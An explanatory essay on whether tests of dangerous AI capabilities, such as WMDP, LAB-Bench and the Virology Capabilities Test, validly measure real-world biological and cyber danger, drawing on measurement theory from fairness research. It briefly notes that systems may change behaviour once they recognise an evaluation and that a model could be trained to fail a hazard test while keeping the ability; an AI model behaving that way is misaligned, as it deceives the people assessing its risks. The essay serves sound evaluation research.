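# Do tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure real-world danger? Construct validity in biological and cyber evaluations

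## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and what would make one valid?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments base high-stakes decisions about releasing models partly on the results.

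Most of these tests are proxy evaluations, in which the model performs a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the dangerous one. Three types are common in biology and computer security. In a multiple-choice knowledge test, the model might have to choose which of four explanations best accounts for a virus culture that has failed to grow. In a capture-the-flag task, a format from hacking competitions, the model attacks a deliberately flawed program or server, such as a website with a badly written login page, to retrieve a hidden line of text (the "flag"). In a short agentic task, the model uses software tools over many steps without a person guiding each one. For example, it might start on one machine in a small test network and have to find a password that lets it copy a file from another.

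Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. An uplift trial measures it by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. Researchers might give a group of novices internet access, give half of them a chatbot as well, and count how many in each half complete a harmless laboratory procedure. Even with human participants, such a trial relies on a proxy, because the harmless procedure stands in for a dangerous one.

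### Why testers use stand-ins

Testers cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. That experiment would be unethical, and for many other threats the full experiment would cost too much. Testers can instead check whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. *Safety Cases* (2024) also justifies such proxy tasks on the grounds that testing directly whether a system can develop a bioweapon would itself be dangerous. Testers have more freedom in computer security because they can build their own network and let a model attack it, but they still cannot let it attack a real hospital.

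*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer can get from a feared cyberattack to tasks that can be tested on a computer. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use.) The developer starts with a risk model that names an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then breaks the feared capability into specific tasks and chooses how to measure performance on them, by automatic scoring or by an experiment with people. To support a claim of safety, the results must show that the model does not make the attacker as effective as someone one tier up, in this example a cybersecurity apprentice.

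Much of the difficulty comes before anyone writes a question. Shah and colleagues give the example of a threshold that a model crosses when it "meaningfully increases" the harm an amateur could do by helping them build a bioweapon. They ask what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count, and say that answering takes "an enormous amount of threat modeling". Two competent teams could answer differently and so write different tests of what both would call the same capability.

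### Constructs, scores and validity

Measurement theorists use the word "construct" for a quantity that one wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as a model's power to help a novice make a pathogen. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns a construct into a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which a tester can observe directly. Accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. Solving olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer the textbook questions, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which also includes common sense and adaptability.

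The vocabulary of construct validity comes from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made the idea famous in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he hears he has failed an exam. Someone who uses the test only to predict sweating needs just that correlation and a description of the conditions. But claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and anyone who makes it has to address rival ones. The test might measure academic ambition instead, in which case a threat to the student's money should produce a different result.

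The same applies to hazard tests. If a model answers 80 of a test's 100 questions correctly, the claim that it could help a novice make a pathogen is an interpretation of that result. This interpretation is more demanding than the ones the psychologists had in mind, which postulated attributes of the person taking the test. Helpfulness to a novice depends on the model, the novice, and what the novice could have found without the model, but the test examines only the model.

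Salaudeen and colleagues, following the American professional standards for testing, define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Construct validity is the part that concerns interpreting a score as a measure of a construct. On this definition, a test has no validity of its own. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) locates validity in the meaning of the scores and extends it to the actions people take based on them. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists disagree, but professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse this view.

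A benchmark can only be judged valid as evidence for a particular claim. A chemistry quiz may be excellent evidence that one model knows more chemistry than another, but poor evidence that either could help produce a nerve agent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, makes this distinction. It uses the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test, and cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability.

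Messick named two ways in which an interpretation can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out parts of what it claims to measure, as a written quiz on laboratory work leaves out manual skill. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, for instance because the wording of the options gives away the answer. Messick held that every assessment has some of both, so a small amount of either does not invalidate a test. Validation means weighing many kinds of evidence, which fairness researchers have since sorted into seven.

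### Four inferences between a score and expected harm

A judgement that a model is dangerous, or safe, on the strength of a proxy score passes through four inferences:

1. from the score to a capability of the model;
2. from that capability to help for a person;
3. from that help to a completed weapon or attack;
4. from completed weapons or attacks to expected harm.

Take an invented case. A new model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions on practical virology, and its predecessor answered 60.

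Inferring a capability from the score requires assuming that the model answered using knowledge it could also use elsewhere. Some of the 80 may be luck. If the model knew 73 of the answers and guessed blindly at the other 27, it would still score about 80. The answer format also affects the score. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then offers London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. Many people who can't answer the open question will get the multiple-choice version right.

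Interpreting low scores also requires assuming that the testers got the model's best performance out of it. The prompting, tools and training used to do this are called elicitation, and they can change a result drastically. Shah and colleagues cite work that raised performance on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, by up to 20 times through tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also points to studies in which systems may change their behaviour once they recognise an evaluation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) holds that agents should score high only if they are capable and low only if they are not.

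Grant that the new model has better command of virology. Whether this helps anybody depends on people asking it the right questions, getting answers instead of refusals, noticing the mistakes, and being unable to learn as much from a search engine. Batalis notes that spotting errors which testers have planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help a user rescue an experiment that has failed. The comparison with other sources is part of what help means here. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other publicly available research or tools would allow. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

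Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the comparison as a ratio, *U*, which divides the performance of people with the model by the performance of people with conventional tools only. If 20 per cent of novices write an adequate laboratory plan using the internet and 30 per cent do so with the model as well, *U* is 1.5. If people succeed only with the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability. They also want a third condition, in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything. *U* will vary between users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who mainly gain information and troubleshooting support, from organised groups, which can pool skills and turn information into operations. States may gain less in relative terms because they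 already have a high level of capability.

Many steps separate a plan for a biological weapon from the weapon itself. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe how an attacker must go from a malicious intention to a biological idea, a genome sequence and then a live organism, and must then culture, test and disperse it. Getting information is typically an early stage. When they reviewed the literature in 2024, they knew of no empirical study that linked access to information through a language model to the later stages.

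Suppose the weapon takes five independent stages, and an unaided novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 32 in 100,000. If the model raises the chance at one stage to 30 per cent, the overall chance rises to 48 in 100,000, one and a half times as high. If it raises the chance at all five stages to 30 per cent, the overall chance is 243 in 100,000, more than seven times the starting figure. If one stage is impossible for a novice and the model doesn't help with it, the overall chance is zero with or without the model. The quiz score is the same in all of these cases. Inferring danger from that score therefore requires an assumption about where the bottlenecks are, because a test of one stage gives no information about the others.

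Expected harm depends partly on quantities that have little to do with the model. Estimating it requires the number of people who try, their chance of success and the damage when they succeed. In the example with one improved stage, a hundred attempts would yield 0.016 additional successful attacks. That is 16 expected deaths at a thousand deaths per attack, and 16,000 at a million. A capable model might also lead more people to try, and better defences might reduce the harm from whatever they release. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks of all kinds against the engineering definition of risk as severity times likelihood. They found that 79 per cent relied on pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure, and that only 36 distinguished levels of severity. This is perhaps forgivable in a hazard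 test, since testing a model can't show how many people want to start a pandemic, but someone must estimate that number before a score can be used to assess risk.

### What hangs on the result

Developers tie these tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model. In the intended process, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the developer defines the threshold, maps it to a measurable score, and sets the pass mark some distance below the danger level. The margin is there because tests can't run continuously, and a model might cross the threshold between two rounds. Practice is looser than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that sets its cyber threshold at the automation of powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. The framework's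 preliminary test for this is performance on public benchmarks such as Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but it gives no score at which safeguards would begin.

These evaluations do inform real decisions. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had intended that level for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy CBRN weapons. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and cited continued improvements in the model's CBRN-related knowledge. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU AI Act also refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and developers of those models take on additional obligations.

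A test that overstates danger leads to unneeded safeguards that hinder legitimate biologists and security engineers, while a falsely reassuring score leads to a dangerous model being released without protection. It is also harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. *Safety Cases* explains that a developer can prove a capability by demonstrating it, whereas failure on the proxy tasks might only mean that the model did not reveal what it can do. Using a low score to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability is called a rule-out, and Shah and colleagues say the tests are typically used this way, to argue that a model needs no mitigations.

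### Two forms of the objection

The critics' complaint has a strong version and a weaker one. The strong version is that the scores provide no information about danger. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* attributes the closest position to sceptics and then responds to it. On this view, benchmarks do not measure the bottlenecks that malicious actors face, so only trials in real laboratories can show what AI changes. Peppin and colleagues come close when they call for analysis of the whole chain rather than of models' biological capabilities alone, but they treat access to information as an important threat to study.

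The strong form is true if some stage that AI does not affect stops every novice, as in the case above where the total stayed at zero. Whether such a stage exists is a factual question about laboratories and people, which measurement theory cannot settle. The strong form is also harder to defend for attackers who already have hands-on skill and lack only a piece of knowledge.

The moderate form holds that the scores support weaker claims than people base on them. Batalis argues for it from ordinary laboratory practice, where a result can be sound and still not support the broader conclusion a reader wants to draw. Similarly, passing a driving exam is only weak evidence of being a good driver. On this view, the remedy is often to narrow the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise warn against discarding an evaluation just because it doesn't support the broadest claim.

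Developers concede much of this. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists construct validity as a limitation of its chemical and biological tests, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the link from evaluation results to real-world harm as an unsolved problem. It is still disputed whether developers' decisions take these limitations into account. Beam's developer rated the model's biological risk "Limited" after combining knowledge tests, agentic tasks, refusal tests and a study with human participants. Combining tests is a reasonable response to the moderate objection if the tests have different weaknesses. But if none of them involves laboratory work, their agreement doesn't show how much the model would help with that work.

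## How does measurement theory from fairness research apply to hazard tests?

Parts of the United States justice system use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One well-known program, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), combines a person's criminal history, associates, drug involvement and early delinquency into a score from one to ten. Its developer, Northpointe, defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But arrest is a poor measure of crime, because police arrest some innocent people and fail to arrest many offenders. Two people who behave identically also have different chances of arrest if police patrol one's neighbourhood more heavily than the other's.

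*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from mismatches like this one between a construct and its operationalisation. Here the construct is a person's risk of committing another crime, and the operationalisation is a prediction of arrest. Computer scientists usually check a predictive model by testing it on cases it did not see in training. That check would not expose the problem with COMPAS because the new cases also record arrests rather than crimes, so a model could predict every arrest correctly and still misjudge who commits crimes.

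Hazard tests can have the same kind of mismatch. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon might count how many biology questions it answers correctly. Repeating the test with new questions only confirms that the model is good at questions of that type.

### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach sort the evidence for construct validity into seven kinds, which they draw from political science, education and psychology. They treat validity as a matter of degree rather than pass or fail. They also want a measurement to be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives a similar result if nothing has changed. One New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year. It is hard to believe that his teaching changed that much.

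Face validity means the scores look plausible. A hazard test would lack it if virologists found the questions irrelevant to work with viruses, or if a weak old model outscored the best current one. This is a weak requirement, and Jacobs and Wallach think COMPAS would probably meet it because the program draws on criminological theory.

A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Developers must state which understanding of the construct they are using, include all the relevant factors and no others, and combine them as they fit together in reality. For a hazard test, that means listing the skills that the feared act requires and showing that the questions cover them.

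Evaluators can easily neglect how the parts combine. Suppose an attack needs five skills, and a model scores 90 per cent on questions about four of them and zero on the fifth. Its average is 72 per cent, the same as a model that scores 72 per cent on each skill. Suppose also that the attacker needs good advice on all five, and each score is the independent chance of getting it. The first model then never gives enough help, while the second gives enough about 19 per cent of the time.

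Scores have convergent validity if they agree with already validated measures of the same construct. Agreement is weak evidence of validity when both measures share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other programs that also count arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this would give a false sense of security. For the same reason, agreement between two multiple-choice biology tests is weaker evidence than agreement between a multiple-choice test and a laboratory trial.

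A test has discriminant validity if its scores track other constructs only as far as those constructs are related to the one it is meant to measure. The developers of a hazard test would have to show that it measures more than a model's general ability, its skill with multiple-choice questions or its willingness to answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures of discriminant validity by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other tests of bias.

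Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better (regression coefficient 0.28) than a shared subject did (0.14).

Desai and colleagues also included WMDP, the public test of weapons-related knowledge, in a group of tests labelled "unsafe behavior". Models' rankings on these tests correlated more strongly with their rankings on capability tests than with one another, and more capable models tended to look less safe. This is weak evidence against WMDP, because the group also contained a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and there is little reason to expect models that know more about chemical weapons to flatter users more. A link with general ability is also not a defect in itself, since a more capable model probably does know more about pathogens. But a hazard score should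 still carry some information beyond general ability. A tester could check this by comparing models of equal general ability to see whether those with higher hazard scores give people more help.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict some other relevant property that researchers observe separately. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with software that American health providers use to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs and treated them as a measure of need. In a study that Jacobs and Wallach describe, Obermeyer and colleagues compared these predictions with patients' actual health and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally ill. For a hazard test, researchers might separately observe how many novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help.

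A test has hypothesis validity if its scores vary as theories about the construct predict, though Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the distinction between this and predictive validity is blurred. If a test measures dangerous biological knowledge, a model whose developers removed such material from its training data should score lower than an otherwise identical model trained on all the data. Shuffling the answer options should not change the scores.

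Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the scores. COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. School districts that judged teachers by their pupils' results encouraged teaching to the test. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail a known hazard test without removing the underlying ability. To defend a hazard test's consequential validity, someone would have to show that using it makes people safer without hindering legitimate researchers too much.

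### What the word "uplift" leaves open

This evidence is of little use until the tester has defined the construct. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a separate step for this, borrowed from the social sciences. The tester starts with a background concept, which is a loose cluster of meanings, and narrows it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that states what to observe. The tester builds an instrument and takes measurements only after this step. In the paper's example, someone who wants to measure demeaning text first chooses which social groups to consider, then lists linguistic patterns that demean those groups, such as comparing people to animals, and decides to count each occurrence. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), observed that machine-learning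 researchers seem to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument.

Uplift is a loose concept of this sort, and its usual definition leaves four things unspecified: who the people are, what they are trying to do, what the alternative is, and how to measure the result. In the earlier example, a new model raises novices' success rate at writing a laboratory plan from 20 per cent with the internet alone to 30 per cent, a ratio of 1.5. If 28 per cent could already succeed with an older chatbot that anybody can download, the ratio over that chatbot is only 1.07, and the new model's developer could call the difference negligible.

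The choice of measure can reverse which of two models ranks as more dangerous. A model that raises the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent triples it, while one that raises it from 40 to 60 per cent multiplies it by 1.5, so the first ranks as more dangerous by ratio. But the second ranks as more dangerous by extra successes, because it produces twenty per hundred people and the first produces two.

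Here are two ways of filling in all four blanks:

| | Novice remakes a known virus | Expert team designs a new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Someone with no laboratory training | Trained scientists with an equipped laboratory |
| With what task | Following published procedures and recovering from mistakes | Predicting how an untried design will behave |
| Compared with what | The internet and textbooks | Specialist software, colleagues and the research literature |
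| To what result | Whether the person finishes at all | How much time and how many failed designs the team saves |

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, each of which describes a standard laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. This test suits the novice case reasonably well, because a beginner who follows published instructions is likely to get stuck when a step fails and the instructions don't explain why. A model that scores highly has some of the knowledge the beginner would need to continue. The evidence is still incomplete, since the beginner may describe the problem badly or lack the manual skill to act on good advice.

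The same test is close to useless for judging how much a model would help the expert team. The experts could answer most of the questions themselves, so a model that gets 95 right may have nothing to offer them. They lack a way to predict how a design that nobody has built will behave, and it is hard to write an answer key for that without doing the experiment. A specialised program for designing proteins might help them a great deal even if it couldn't answer any of the questions. Because the score can overstate or understate how much a system would help experts, a developer who presented it as evidence about "biological uplift" in general would mislead anyone worried about expert teams.

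Is uplift contested in the way that fairness is? Jacobs and Wallach call fairness essentially contested because people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. The dispute over COMPAS was one such conflict. Critics objected that the program's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for Black and white defendants. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a program that makes mistakes generally can't satisfy both standards.

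Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in the first and 20 in the second, and a program flags 80 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of everyone else in each group. Its error rates are the same for both groups. But it flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 (80 per cent) reoffend, and 32 in the second, of whom 16 (50 per cent) reoffend. Choosing whether to equalise the error rates or the share of flagged people who reoffend is a value judgement, and Jacobs and Wallach object that presenting it as mathematics hides that judgement from the people it affects.

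Most disagreements about uplift are milder than this. The word is vague, but most of its meanings are compatible. For example, a model can help novices a lot and experts very little, and a developer can measure and publish both effects.

Choosing which alternative to compare a model with comes closer to a real conflict. If novices' success rate with each of five successive models is 1.1 times their rate with the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small uplift while the rate rises by 61 per cent overall. Whether the comparison should include models that rivals have already released depends partly on who should bear responsibility, and no experiment can settle that. People can also agree on every measurement and still disagree about how large an increase is acceptable.

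### The same problems in AI benchmarks generally

Vague constructs are common in AI testing. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, questioned whether a few famous benchmarks could represent general ability. Desai and colleagues draw on that work to explain why vagueness also makes a benchmark hard to criticise. If two reasoning benchmarks give conflicting results, we can't tell from the scores alone whether one is faulty or their developers meant different things by "reasoning".

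*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

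The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which include many developers' own hazard tests. Its percentages therefore describe common practice in a research field and can't be used to fault a particular biosecurity test.

Yu and colleagues' review is closer to the subject, since all 210 benchmarks it covers concern safety. Of these, 81 per cent tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 68 per cent relied on single exchanges with a model. Only 38 per cent explicitly tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Yu and colleagues describe the typical result as a proxy of a proxy, because designers turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts and then turn the answers into a number. Halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that users encounter, because nobody has established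 how the scale relates to that harm.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts only as indicating trends. Their sample mixes hazard tests with tests for bias and toxic language, and the figure for single exchanges does not apply to agentic tests.

To test a model's safeguards, testers send it harmful requests, often in disguise, and report an attack success rate, usually the share of requests for which they obtained a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between these rates don't support the conclusions people draw. They hold that a comparison is valid only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately.

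One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported a success rate of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a rival. The new method was given 392 attempts at each request, and the rival was given one. A method that works 1 per cent of the time on each attempt has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392. The researchers liken this comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

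Marking errors can create an apparent difference between models where none exists. In another of their examples, two models give harmful answers to half of all requests, and an automated judge marks 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. But the judge reports an average success rate of 60 per cent for the first model and 46 per cent for the second, because its errors differ between them. For the first model, it catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless ones. For the second, it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore hide a bias against one model.

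The point about repeated attempts also applies to hazard tests, where the right number of attempts depends on the threat. Someone trying to break into a server can sometimes run a hundred candidate programs and see at once which one works, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in a hundred. A novice in a laboratory may need weeks to find out whether one piece of advice was good and can't tell beforehand which of a hundred answers to trust, so the success rate for single answers is a better measure of the novice's chances. If one developer allows ten attempts per question and another allows one, their scores are not comparable even when the questions are identical.

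### Applying the framework without outcomes

When software misjudges defendants or patients, fairness researchers can compare its scores with those people's actual arrests, illnesses and complaints. Hazard testers mostly can't make this kind of comparison, because there is almost no equivalent data on catastrophic misuse of AI.

Testers would learn little by waiting to see whether attacks happen. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, and AI doubles this to 4 per cent. The chance of five years without an attack is about 90 per cent if AI has no effect and 82 per cent if it doubles the risk, so five years without an attack would be only weak evidence that AI had no effect. A high score can also look like a false alarm if it leads a developer to add safeguards that prevent the harm. Courts face a similar problem when they jail defendants with high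 risk scores, since people in prison have few chances to reoffend.

Yu and colleagues propose relating test scores to the real world with a method that depends heavily on usage data. They multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of harmful request by how often such requests occur in actual conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the failure rate was 2.2 per cent for self-harm and 4.9 per cent for hateful or toxic content. Requests for hateful or toxic content were also nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high. Nobody has comparable data on how often people seriously try to build a biological weapon. Such attempts are rare, the people who make them have reason to hide their purpose, and one success could matter more than millions of ordinary requests.

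However, the contrast with fairness research is a matter of degree, because fairness researchers often see outcomes only through another flawed proxy, such as arrest records. Within hazard testing, outcome data are scarcest for mass-casualty biological attacks. More data exist for cyberattacks, because criminals often break into computer systems and investigators can sometimes reconstruct how they did it.

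The lack of outcomes to compare with scores does weaken the framework in one respect. Comparing scores with patients' health exposed the fault in the healthcare software, and without a similar comparison nobody can say how much harm a hazard score of 80 corresponds to. The remaining evidence can more easily reveal a bad test than confirm a good one. A test might cover the right topics, agree with other tests and behave as theory predicts, yet still overstate the danger because of a practical obstacle its designers overlooked. A sceptic could fairly complain that a framework that only finds faults is little use to someone who must decide next week whether to release a model.

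Testers can assess a hazard test's predictive validity without observing a catastrophe. Jacobs and Wallach note that the separate observation used to check a measurement can be upstream or downstream of the construct. Testers can therefore compare hazard scores with what a model learned in training, which is upstream of its ability to help a novice, and with a novice's performance on a harmless procedure, which is downstream but far short of a disaster. These comparisons test parts of the chain from score to harm. The other parts have to be supported by arguments about what attackers would still find difficult.

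The shortage of outcomes also makes a careful definition more necessary. A court that adopts a bad risk score will build up a record of cases that can reveal the mistake, but a developer that tests for the wrong kind of uplift may get no sign of it until an attack happens. Before running the test, the developer therefore has to decide whose abilities, which task, what alternative and what result it cares about, and give reasons for those choices. It can publish the choices and reasons even if it can't publish the questions. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the definition from the instrument lets people outside machine learning join the debate. A virologist or a health official, for example, could dispute the developer's choice of alternative without seeing the questions.

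## Do multiple-choice tests show whether a model can help make a biological weapon?

Multiple-choice tests supply much of the published evidence about AI and biological weapons. In June 2025 Ho and Berg, for the research organisation Epoch AI, audited the biological evaluations of eight AI developers. They found no published information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) ran any. Benchmarks, meaning sets of closed questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The most common benchmarks were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

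### How the tests work

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first set out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions about knowledge the attacker would need. Because the benchmark is public, they avoided the most dangerous facts and asked about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms a part of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

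Each WMDP question has four options, one of them correct. Li and colleagues count 1,520 biology questions, though later users of the test report 1,273. GPT-4, the strongest model Li and colleagues tested, answered 81.6 per cent of the biology questions correctly. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* later gave biology scores between 78.1 and 86.4 per cent for four open-weight models, which anyone can download.

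FutureHouse, a research organisation, built LAB-Bench to find out whether AI systems could be useful assistants to biologists. In ProtocolQA, one of its parts, the model gets a published laboratory procedure with a step changed or removed and has to work out from the bad result which step to correct. SeqQA covers 15 kinds of routine work with DNA and other sequences. LitQA2 has questions whose answers usually appear in a single scientific paper. The four models in Meta's tests scored below human experts on every part except LitQA2, where a tool for searching the relevant papers raised their scores greatly. Ho and Berg, who had results from stronger models such as Claude Opus 4, judged both LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

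SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about experiments that have gone wrong. They aimed for questions whose answers can't be found on the internet, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model earns the point only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities.

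A new version of VCT came out in July 2026 with 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image. On the other 107, experts scored 21.1 per cent. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 open-weight models on these text-only questions, and the best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent. The same 13 models took three related SecureBio tests:

| Test | Subject | Expert reference score | Best open-weight model |
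|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | Virology experiments that have gone wrong | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems with written answers | 14% | 47.9% |

The human figures are only rough guides. For every test except VCT, SecureBio says only that the reference score exceeds the mean or median expert's. On the pathogen and molecular biology tests, experts answered only questions from their own fields, while the models answered all of them. The best closed models may also score higher than the table shows. SecureBio reports that a model it examined before release beat state-of-the-art scores in question-and-answer testing.

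### Guessing and the answer format

Random guessing produces very different scores on these tests. A random guess on a WMDP question has a one-in-four chance of being right. A VCT question requires a separate choice about whether to select each statement, so four statements allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024. Only one of those answers gets credit, so the chance of guessing it is about 6 per cent with four statements and 0.1 per cent with ten.

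A simple correction for guessing assumes that the model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score on four-option questions is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-4 scored 81.6 per cent, which gives a *k* of 75.5 per cent. That is probably still too high, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will be right half the time by guessing between the other two.

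VCT's marking has the opposite effect and makes everyone look worse. Suppose every question has six statements, and the person or model judges each one independently. An expert who is right about 78 per cent of the statements would get only 22.5 per cent of the questions entirely right, while a model that is right about 91 per cent would get 57 per cent. The model would score two and a half times as high as the expert, although its accuracy on single statements is only a sixth higher. Strict marking compares them fairly only if a single piece of bad advice would have serious consequences.

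Meta's private test of biological knowledge, the BioKnowledge Proxy, has 200 questions with one correct answer and another 100 with several. Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's models, scored 71.8 per cent on the single-answer questions and 40.7 per cent on the others. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from their content. Still, a reader who saw only one score would get a very different impression of the model depending on which score it was.

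Models also outscore experts on World-Class Biology, which has no answer options, so the multiple-choice format can't be the only reason they do better. A different problem with that test is that three language models marked each written answer by majority vote, and all three were also among the 13 models taking the test.

### Answering without the question

Models can earn some of their points on WMDP from the answer options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the text of the biology questions and showed three models only the four options. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.67 per cent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 per cent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 per cent. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32 per cent, whereas three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20.

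Leaked answers don't explain the result for Llama 3.3, which did best. Its developer says its training data ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024.

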